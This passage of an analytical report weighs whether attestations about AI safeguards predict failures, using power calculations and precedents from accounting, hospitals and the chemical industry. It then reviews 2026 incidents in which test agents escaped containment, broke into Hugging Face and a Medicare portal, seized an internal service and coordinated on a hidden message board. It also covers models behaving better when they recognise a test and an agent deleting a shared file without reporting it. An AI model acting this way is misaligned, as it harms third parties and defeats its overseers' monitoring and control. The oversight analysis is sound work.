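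With the invented rates, T is 7.84 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 235 developer-years in each group. With five developers in each group, that would take 47 years. Over that time, researchers could expect about 47 failures in the group without attestation and about 24 in the group with it.

The next table shows how many years of observation are needed under different assumptions, with five developers in each group and the same power and significance level.

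| Failures a year per developer without attestation | Attestation cuts failures by 90% | By 70% | By 50% | By 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43 | 83 | 188 | 592 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 21 | 47 | 148 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 30 |

If attestation prevented nine failures in ten, researchers might be able to show this in about a decade. A 30% cut would also be valuable, but at 0.2 failures a year it would take almost 150 years to detect. In accounting, by contrast, about 850 reports in each group would have been enough to detect the difference between the rates of 2.4% and 0.72% in the first table, and auditors issued several thousand reports a year.

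A short study could easily suggest that attestation does not work, even if it halves the risk of failure. At the invented rates, the expected totals after five years would be five failures among developers without attestation and 2.5 among those with it. But in about 23% of such studies, the developers with attestation would have at least as many failures as the others by chance.

Even the 47-year study would measure the benefit only roughly. If it found that attestation had halved the failure rate, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 18% to about 70%. A legislator weighing the benefit against the cost would want a more precise estimate.

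All these figures are also optimistic, because the formula assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. A poorly managed developer may fail repeatedly, and a flaw in shared software may cause failures at every developer that uses it. Researchers would then learn less from each failure and need more years of data. Models, safeguards and attestation standards would also change over 47 years, so the study would average over practices that developers had long abandoned.

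### Counting smaller failures

Researchers would need less time if they counted minor failures, such as a classifier going down for an hour or letting through a forbidden but harmless request. These might happen ten times as often as serious failures. If attestation also halved minor failures, from two a year to one at each developer, five developers in each group could provide enough data in under five years.

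This helps only if small failures correlate with serious ones. Many safety managers believe they do, following Heinrich. He used insurers' accident records to propose a fixed ratio of one death or serious injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. His theory holds that minor and serious accidents arise from similar risks. According to *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*, British railways, German industry and Australian mines study near misses or minor accidents to find errors and defects in their systems. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* notes that the theory is still widely used, although some researchers object that accidents result mainly from poor management systems.

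Evidence from construction is much less encouraging. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined 17 years of injury records. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. The researchers found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, and concluded that the recordable injuries occurred almost entirely at random. The paper's total of more than 3 trillion worker-hours looks like a mistake, since it would require about 88 million full-time workers a year.

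They also showed that the rate is weak evidence of how safe a single company is. One of their invented companies has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. The two records are statistically indistinguishable, even though the first rate is almost twice the second. Companies nevertheless use such differences to choose contractors and judge managers.

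There are two possible explanations for why minor injury rates showed no link with deaths. Minor and fatal accidents may have different causes, as a cut finger and a collapsing crane do. Or the rates may be too noisy to show a real link. In either case, a low rate of minor injuries is poor evidence that a company will avoid deaths.

Researchers studying AI developers could reduce the problem by choosing small failures that arise in the same way as the serious ones they fear. For example, a weapons classifier being off for an hour is a better proxy for an eleven-month gap than a chatbot's rude answer is. But researchers could confirm that the proxy works only by comparing it with serious failures, and they need a proxy because serious failures are scarce.

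### Near misses

Near misses, such as an attempted theft of model weights that a second control stopped, often resemble disasters more than minor failures do. But researchers usually learn of a near miss only if someone chooses to report it.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million incident reports filed over a decade in English hospitals, 70% of which described incidents that did the patient no harm. Acute hospitals filed about 67,000 reports in the system's first three years and almost 1.1 million in 2013 alone, an almost fiftyfold rise in the yearly number. The researchers attribute this growth to the spread of the system and the willingness of staff to use it. It is not evidence of an equal rise in danger.

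Howell and colleagues compared hospitals and found no significant association between the overall rate of incident reporting and either mortality or patient satisfaction. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff felt that the hospital encouraged it, and lower where they believed that the hospital punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were weak, but they suggest that a high count can reflect an open culture. The researchers advise against using reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is.

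Preparing for an attestation might well lead an AI developer's staff to log near misses they would previously have ignored. The developer would then appear to get worse just as its controls improved. Automatic logs would help, because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report, but they record only the events engineers thought to look for.

### More safeguards, and comparisons over time

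A large developer runs many safeguards, so researchers could follow each one separately. With ten safeguards at each developer, five developers would provide 50 safeguard-years of data every year. If each safeguard failed 0.2 times a year without attestation and 0.1 times with it, such a study would take under five years.

The gain comes entirely from the extra failures, though. If the 0.2 failures a year were the developer's total, divided among its safeguards, each safeguard would fail only 0.02 times a year. The study would then need 2,352 safeguard-years in each group, which at 50 a year would again take 47 years.

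Safeguards at one company also share managers, engineers and software, so they tend to fail together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of safeguards by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number at each developer and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten safeguards at each developer and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the ten provide only as much information as about 2.7 independent ones. The five-year study would then take 17 years. Evidence from accounting gives some reason to expect such a correlation, since the weaknesses that best predicted fraud were company-wide.

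Researchers can also compare each developer's failures before and after it begins to obtain attestations. Its size, main products and much of its culture stay roughly the same, so differences between companies in these respects cannot distort the result. If good records of earlier failures exist, researchers need to wait only for the data from after attestations begin.

However, the developer will also release more capable models, attract different users and get better at noticing failures. It may have sought attestation because it had just had an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably look better anyway. Researchers could correct for some of this by following developers that had not yet begun to attest over the same period, but there are so few developers that each one kept for comparison would leave one fewer in which to observe the effect of attestation.

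## Whether findings from accounting carry over to AI safeguards

In accounting, the odds of fraud roughly double given an adverse report on a company's controls and fall by about a tenth given a clean one. Researchers will probably have no comparable figures for AI developers for many years, so people may want to apply the accounting figures to them.

Applying the accounting findings to AI safeguards would assume that these safeguards resemble financial controls in four ways. Examiners would need a common standard for an effective control, and outsiders would need an agreed way to recognise a failure afterwards. Controls would have to change slowly enough for last year's report to remain relevant. Failures would also have to come mostly from the organisation itself rather than from attackers.

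### A common standard

Donelson and colleagues could pool reports on thousands of companies because auditors shared one definition of a material weakness. AI developers each set their own standard, so two developers could both truthfully report success even if one's classifier missed ten times as many dangerous requests as the other's.

Pooling such reports could reverse the result. A strict developer would report many weaknesses and might rarely fail, while a lenient one would report few and might fail often. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that reporting more weaknesses predicts fewer failures.

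Outside examinations also vary. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage. When an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and whether it is published.

A reader can more safely compare one developer's reports over time, if the company keeps its definitions fixed. But Zhu found that developers often change their commitments without pointing this out.

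### Recognising a failure afterwards

Many accounting errors eventually come to light when a customer does not pay or stock is missing from the warehouse, and the company then has to correct what it published. A failure of an AI safeguard may stay hidden, because someone who tricks a model into giving weapons instructions has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may mistake the conversation for help with chemistry homework.

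Computer security researchers have the same difficulty. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) cites industry estimates that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public.

Suppose attackers get past the safeguards of two AI developers ten times each in a year. The developer with good monitoring finds and reports eight of these failures, and the one with poor monitoring finds two. If the first developer rightly received the better control report, a researcher counting known failures would find four times as many after the better report as after the worse one.

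AI developers that keep their users' conversations have an advantage here, because they can search them again later with better tools and may find failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's staff searched old conversations this way after discovering that its biological classifiers had been off. But a company can't search conversations with a stolen model running on someone else's computers, and outsiders still depend on the company to do the search and publish what it finds.

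### How quickly a report goes out of date

A company can use the same two-signature rule for a decade, so an annual report on it can still be largely accurate a year later. AI developers constantly adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change their behaviour too. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

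The paper proposes that examiners state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an examiner might find that a classifier catches weapons requests written in code. If the developer then released a model that understood more kinds of code, the finding would lapse until someone repeated the test.

Some parts of a developer, such as its governance and safety culture, change much more slowly. The paper recommends examining these periodically and using continuous automated monitoring for things like software settings. The accounting evidence is most useful for the slower-changing parts, because company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud, while weaknesses in single processes did not clearly do so. A year-old disclosure that too few people were checking the safeguards might still be a useful warning long after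 the test results in the same report had become obsolete.

### Attackers from outside

Accounting fraud and attacks on AI safeguards are both deliberate, but fraud is usually committed by a few managers inside the company. An outsider attacking a safeguard can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

A payment control that works 999 times in 1,000 will usually leave errors too small to matter to investors. But if a classifier blocks 99.9% of forbidden requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anyone who succeeds can then reuse the wording or share it. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their chances may be higher.

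Westland tested directly whether Sarbanes-Oxley reports predict security breaches. He collected reports from 3,398 companies on the two main American stock exchanges between 2005 and 2015, and matched them with a public list of 388 breaches, 213 of which had occurred at 184 of the listed companies.

His abstract reports large differences between types of breach. Auditors' adverse opinions accompanied 100% of credit card breaches and around 33% of breaches by insiders. Auditors had judged the controls effective in 88% of breaches involving a portable device, such as a stolen laptop. The reports were poor at identifying weakness to hacking. He also reports that outside attestations were three times as informative as executives' certifications.

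The paper's own statistics do not support most of this. The three percentages appear to be regression coefficients, not shares of breaches. In one regression, of companies that had suffered a breach, an auditor's clean opinion had a coefficient of −0.995 for credit card breaches. This means that the probability of a card breach was almost 100 percentage points lower with a clean opinion, holding the other variables constant, not that every card breach came with an adverse opinion.

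In the same regression, the executives' certification that controls were effective had a coefficient of +0.991. For a company with a clean opinion from both its executives and its auditors, the two effects almost cancel out. The result therefore depends on companies whose executives and auditors disagreed, and there were probably few of those, since the whole list contains only 12 card breaches. The card result is statistically significant, but the estimates for insiders and portable devices are not and could easily have arisen by chance.

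The claim that outside attestations are three times as informative as executives' certifications comes from a separate model of the time between breaches. Westland assumed that these times follow a bell curve, and gave companies with no recorded breach an average gap of ten years. The model linked an auditor's clean opinion to a change of 175 days and an executive's certification to a change of 59 days, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

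The paper also contradicts itself about this model. The model explains 0.66% of the variation, but the text reports this as about two-thirds. In the regression results, breaches come sooner after clean reports, but in the policy recommendations drawn from those results, they come later. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that outside attestations are three times as informative.

The finding on hacking is more believable, though it doesn't rule out a link. The reports and audit fees together explained only about 4% of the variation in hacking, and neither type of report was significantly associated with it. Companies that suffered any kind of breach also did not differ significantly from other companies in their control reports. For management's assertion under Section 404, the data are compatible with a difference of about two percentage points in either direction. A gap of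 that size could matter, because auditors were giving adverse opinions in only about 2% of cases by 2009.

It was also a hard test for reports on financial controls, because Section 404 does not require the auditor to check whether staff secure their laptops. A fairer test would compare an AI developer's claims about a classifier with that classifier's later failures.

*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) provides better evidence that work on financial controls can affect security. Liu studied auditors whom PCAOB inspectors had criticised for their testing of computer controls, and auditors who had learned from a breach at another client. When these auditors improved their testing, their clients became significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. The pressure to improve came from outside the client, so the result is harder to explain by careful companies choosing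 careful auditors.

In interviews, accounting partners and other professionals told Liu that auditors explain how a client's financial and other data systems connect, and give the client a reason to strengthen its controls. The study measures the effect of better testing, not how well an auditor's verdict predicts a breach, so it cannot provide a likelihood ratio. But it suggests that an organisation's own diligence matters even when the threat comes from outside.

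Failures at AI developers come from both internal lapses and attackers. Anthropic's contractors used models without biological classifiers for eleven months, and no attacker caused this. The accounting research is a reasonable guide to lapses of this kind, but a much weaker guide to whether a determined attacker will get around a classifier that is switched on.

### Security certificates and hospital attestations

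Many technology companies already pay outsiders to examine their security. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over its customers' data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. If SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates predicted fewer breaches, that finding would be closer to the AI case than any from financial reporting.

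A brief search in December 2026 found no study of whether companies with SOC 2 or ISO 27001 later have fewer breaches. Researchers have mostly measured commercial effects. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), for example, tests how the stock market reacted when companies earned certification under ISO 27001 or Cyber Essentials, a British scheme.

Schoenfeld found in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that about 29% of S&P 500 companies obtain SOC audits, which include SOC 2. These audits can be thorough. For example, an audit of Amazon's cloud business covers 92 controls. Companies with SOC audits paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees than comparable companies without them.

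Schoenfeld treats the fees as a minimum estimate of the benefits, assuming that managers buy an audit only when it is worth the price. That may be right, but the benefit could be winning customers who insist on seeing a report, and a company would win them even if the audit never prevented a breach.

The best available test of a security attestation comes from American hospitals. Hospitals could attest that they met government standards for the "meaningful use" of electronic health records. The scheme also aimed to make them protect patients' data. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how their breaches changed over time.

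Hospitals that attested to the first stage of the standards had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell in the long run. The researchers found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

This modestly supports the idea that attestation can accompany better protection against outsiders, at least for a while. The early rise in accidental breaches is harder to interpret, because staff may have made mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or hospitals may have started noticing mistakes they had previously missed.

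An earlier study of 243 hospitals by the same researchers, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), was less encouraging. It found that in hospitals with mature security operations, breaches harmed compliance but compliance did not affect actual security. If the leading AI developers resemble those hospitals, their compliance statements may reveal little about which of them is safest.

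### Promises without penalties

The law requires financial control reports, whereas frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted in 1989, is a closer precedent in this respect. Public opinion of the industry had worsened during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

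*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme worked. Every member of the industry association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain kinds of programme but set no targets for cutting pollution, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the result, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

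To test whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved no faster than non-members. In two of the four statistical models, they improved significantly more slowly. In the other two, which controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities, the gap was not significant. Those two models relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is safest to conclude that the programme showed no benefit, not that it did harm.

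Non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their previous pace. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, which on its own would have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may still have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. Similarly, a general improvement in AI safeguards would be poor evidence that published frameworks had caused it.

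Members may have looked dirtier in this study because they reported their emissions more accurately, and its models explained little of the variation between companies. However, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants with a method designed to correct for which companies chose to join, and also found no reduction in pollution.

However, the programme seems to have made accidents less likely, by an estimated 69% in a study of 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 that also corrected for which companies joined. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary promises by AI developers may work better against the theft of model weights, which badly harms the developer, than against misuse that harms other people.

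In 2005 the programme began to require third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Adding outside certification to a voluntary scheme therefore does not guarantee a measurable improvement, although if the scheme had already prevented many accidents, certification might have had fewer left to prevent.

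King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's programme, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The nuclear programme had fewer members and the backing of a government regulator. The industry body twice showed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers now face oversight somewhere between the two. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework and usually judges its own performance.

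### Systems that behave differently under test

A clerk who knows that an auditor is watching may follow the two-signature rule with unusual care. The auditor can avoid this problem by checking forms from an ordinary day in March, which the clerk signed without knowing they would be checked. The contents of a payment form do not change on their own in response to an audit.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) found that models engaged in less covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules, when they recognised that they were being tested than when they did not. A developer could therefore run an honest test, get a good result and still be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

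The problem is most serious for safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself, particularly those that depend on the model's training. It matters much less for a lock on a data centre door or a simple program that filters requests. The model's equivalent of the forms from March would be records of real work, chosen after the model had finished it. These records would help only if monitoring had captured what the model did and the model had not treated the monitored work as another test.

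Findings from accounting don't show how much to discount a good result for this reason. A developer's claim that a model behaved well in tests therefore deserves less weight than a claim that a filter blocked a stated share of attacks, even if the two tests were equally large.

### Testing a safeguard directly

AI safeguards are easier to study than accounting controls in one respect, because outsiders can test them directly. Anyone with an account can send a public AI model a forbidden request and see how it responds, whereas an investor who doubts the two-signature rule cannot send the company a false invoice to see whether it pays.

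If a tester makes 300 attempts to get past the classifier, chosen at random from a defined set, and the classifier blocks them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of the attempts in that set. This test might take an afternoon, whereas waiting for enough serious failures to compare developers could take decades. An outsider could also repeat a small test every day to check operating effectiveness over a whole year, and would soon notice if someone had switched the classifier off.

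But 300 attempts by ordinary testers give no such assurance about a skilled attacker who invents a new method. Some tests also require experts who can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. A developer may also ban users who keep asking.

Testers with only public access cannot test many important safeguards, including the protection of model weights and the monitoring of models that a company uses internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls assessments that use only public information and products "valuable but insufficient", partly because outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions behind a published result.

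## What has failed at AI developers, and what they had claimed

Outsiders can't test a safeguard that runs only inside a company, so they have to judge it by its known failures. Few are on record, but 2026 added several well-documented cases. For each case, it helps to ask what the developer had said about the safeguard, whether that statement covered the part that failed, who discovered the failure, and how long it took the public to hear of it.

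### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The test measured how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off the safeguards that its released products use, to see the models' full abilities. The remaining safeguard was containment, the controls meant to keep the models off the open internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the models got past those controls and looked for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

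A search in December 2026 found no public statement from before the incident about how well OpenAI isolated such tests. The central promise of its Preparedness Framework concerned models that it deploys. In the week it revealed the break-in, the company published a post about safeguards for models that work for long periods, but it had deliberately left those safeguards off during the test. In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment" and explained how that isolation had failed.

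OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The technical report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a task by itself) using an improvised message board that agents had set up, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
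- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the security test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The next day, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
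- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July, an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's systems led staff to investigate. They connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face therefore discovered and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's disclosure came quickly, eight days after the intrusion ended, but this was eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents on the internet without permission.

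OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, two weeks before the intrusion began, but people failed to respond to it properly. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its significance, although another team had seen it in May. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board. If one team knows about a problem and the people who could act on it do not, the failure is more like the company-wide weaknesses that predicted fraud in accounting than a flaw in one filter.

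The case also shows how a report on controls as of a single date could have misled readers. An auditor can find a payment control effective if the company repairs it before the end of the year. An examiner giving an opinion on containment as of 7 July might well have found OpenAI's controls effective in the same way, because the company had just repaired the flaws it knew about. The agents were back on the internet a day later. A report that also covered the previous two months would have had to mention the incidents of May, June and early July, which would have given readers good reason to worry.

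OpenAI later tested whether its normal safeguards would have helped. It found that running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer, run on records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for, so they are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would perform in an unfamiliar incident.

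Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. However, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that the company had not disclosed some matters.

### The Medicare portal and other escapes

A few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI research model entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

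The delay was much longer this time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the access occurred on 18 June and that OpenAI notified the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September. The public learned of the access about two weeks after that. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The government may be partly responsible for the last two weeks of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

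Hugging Face had detected its intruder and reported the intrusion publicly, which gave OpenAI a lead. The Australian government apparently learned of the access only because OpenAI told it. This failure might still be unknown if OpenAI had not reviewed its models' past behaviour and disclosed what it found.

OpenAI has since published many more cases. The total had reached 19 by 16 October, with most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In these cases agents misbehaved, but we can't count each one as a failed safeguard without knowing which control should have stopped it and what OpenAI had said about that control.

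Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, each revealed further escapes on the same day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

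AISI also lost control of some dangerous models, although it employs specialists in testing them. This suggests that models had become too capable for the usual containment methods at several organisations at once. Treating the escapes as independent evidence of carelessness at each organisation would therefore probably count one underlying problem several times.

### Why California's law did not apply

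SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it voluntarily. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer. Getting past a control is not the same as deceiving the people who run it, though one could argue that agents that seized an internal service and broke into another company came close.

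In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

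The word "could" would bring the law closer to the accounting definition of a material weakness, which depends on what a defect might let through. The change would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare case. But it would not cover a safeguard that stays off for months inside a developer's own systems, because no third party's security is involved. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his original bill, SB 1047.

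### What Anthropic has reported about itself

Anthropic had listed classifiers among its ASL-3 protections before the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers came to light, and its February 2026 risk report rated the risk "very low" while the gap was still open. OpenAI had apparently made no relevant claims before the Hugging Face break-in.

It is unclear whether the promise about classifiers covered the contractors, because Anthropic also said that it exempts some users after vetting them. The February rating clearly covered them, since Anthropic later wrote that it should have been "low". Of all the cases, this comes closest to a company issuing a clean report during a failure. Anthropic found the gap itself and disclosed it in its August report, so people could have relied on the February rating for about six months before it was corrected.

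In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed two shortfalls besides the late evaluations and missing techniques. It had replaced the tasks it had named for testing a model's autonomy, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. The more substantial shortfall concerned the safety margin in its evaluations. The policy called for a margin that would let a model be scaled up by a factor of six before the next test without crossing a dangerous threshold unnoticed. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

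As with the late evaluations, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy. It resolved the ambiguity about the tasks and noted that its methods could not yet predict the margin with confidence. Each change may have been reasonable, since a rule that nobody can follow gives no protection. But a researcher who compared the number of breaches before and after the changes would see an improvement that came partly from easier rules.

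Anthropic keeps some promises that outsiders can check. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It said that it had become hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

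### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

A developer can also break a promise about its procedures without any safeguard failing. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It will assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own precautions.

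The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had not done this. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the documents OpenAI published with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of the law.

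OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under that framework.

That answer is fair for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a serious assessment under a different name, but it is less convincing for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that danger, an awkward omission given that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test in July. The documents support the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI did not publish tiers. It is harder to say whether failing to publish them broke the law, because OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately and might argue that the framework requires no more.

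Outsiders could spot the missing tier within days by reading three documents, because the framework had stated exactly what OpenAI would produce. This makes the omission useful as evidence, although a missing tier does not make a model more dangerous. No outsider could have spotted the gap in Anthropic's classifiers or the decision in June to let OpenAI's test continue.

### How far the earlier claims reached

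| Case | Earlier claim | Did the claim cover the failure? | Who found it | Wait before the developer's failure became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | None found about the isolation of tests | No | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days after the intrusion ended |
| Medicare portal | None found about research models reaching outside websites | No | Apparently OpenAI | About 14 weeks |
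| Anthropic's classifiers off for contractors | Classifiers among its ASL-3 protections; risk "very low" | The rating did; the promise about classifiers is unclear | Anthropic | At least 11 months after the gap began |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers (alleged) | A tier for each new model in four categories | Yes | The Midas Project | About 3 months after the first release without tiers |

Only the missing tiers clearly broke a precise earlier commitment, and that commitment was about paperwork. A study that counted only failures of safeguards a developer had vouched for would leave out the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious event in the table. OpenAI would look better because it had said nothing specific about containment. A study of attestations would therefore also have to count failures in areas where the developer made no claim, and report them separately.

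These four cases cannot establish a correlation between claims and failures. They come from only two companies, and the table includes only cases where something went wrong, so it leaves out every safeguard that a developer vouched for and that held.

### Looking harder and appearing worse

OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often in the table partly because they have published so much about themselves. After the break-in, OpenAI used improved detection methods to search the records of millions of past runs for similar behaviour. Most of the 19 cases it had published by October dated from May or June. A developer with the same failures would have fewer to report if it didn't search for them, and would appear to have none if it published nothing.

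Disclosure dates can also mislead. A chart of OpenAI's cases by month of publication would suggest that the company's behaviour got worse between July and October, but the cases happened mostly in a cluster in late spring, with few afterwards. Charting cases by the month they happened is more accurate, though it may undercount recent failures because the company has had less time to find them.

Hospitals have the same problem, and Howell and colleagues advised against judging them by how many incidents their staff report. AI developers have a stronger reason not to disclose incidents, because a developer that publishes a breakout draws headlines about it, whereas a hospital's reports go into a national system with other hospitals' reports.

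Developers don't control what users report, but user reports can be distorted in other ways. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model categorized the incidents, rating 41% as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The site describes the entries as reports, not verified events.

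These numbers depend heavily on how many people use an agent and how readily they complain. An agent popular with programmers, who often post about software faults, will collect more reports than an equally unreliable one that accountants use. Readers can't calculate failure rates from the totals without knowing how many tasks each agent performed. A developer could solve this problem for its own cases by publishing how many runs it searched, how it chose them and how often its search method misses a known incident. Readers could then distinguish a developer that found ten escapes in a thousand runs from one that found ten in ten million.

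### Measuring from outside

An independent tester can give every model the same tasks, so developers gain no advantage by staying silent. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes its own test items and keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. It also collects attacks through public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which developer made them.

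Gray Swan ran a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, testing 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeating each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

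| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
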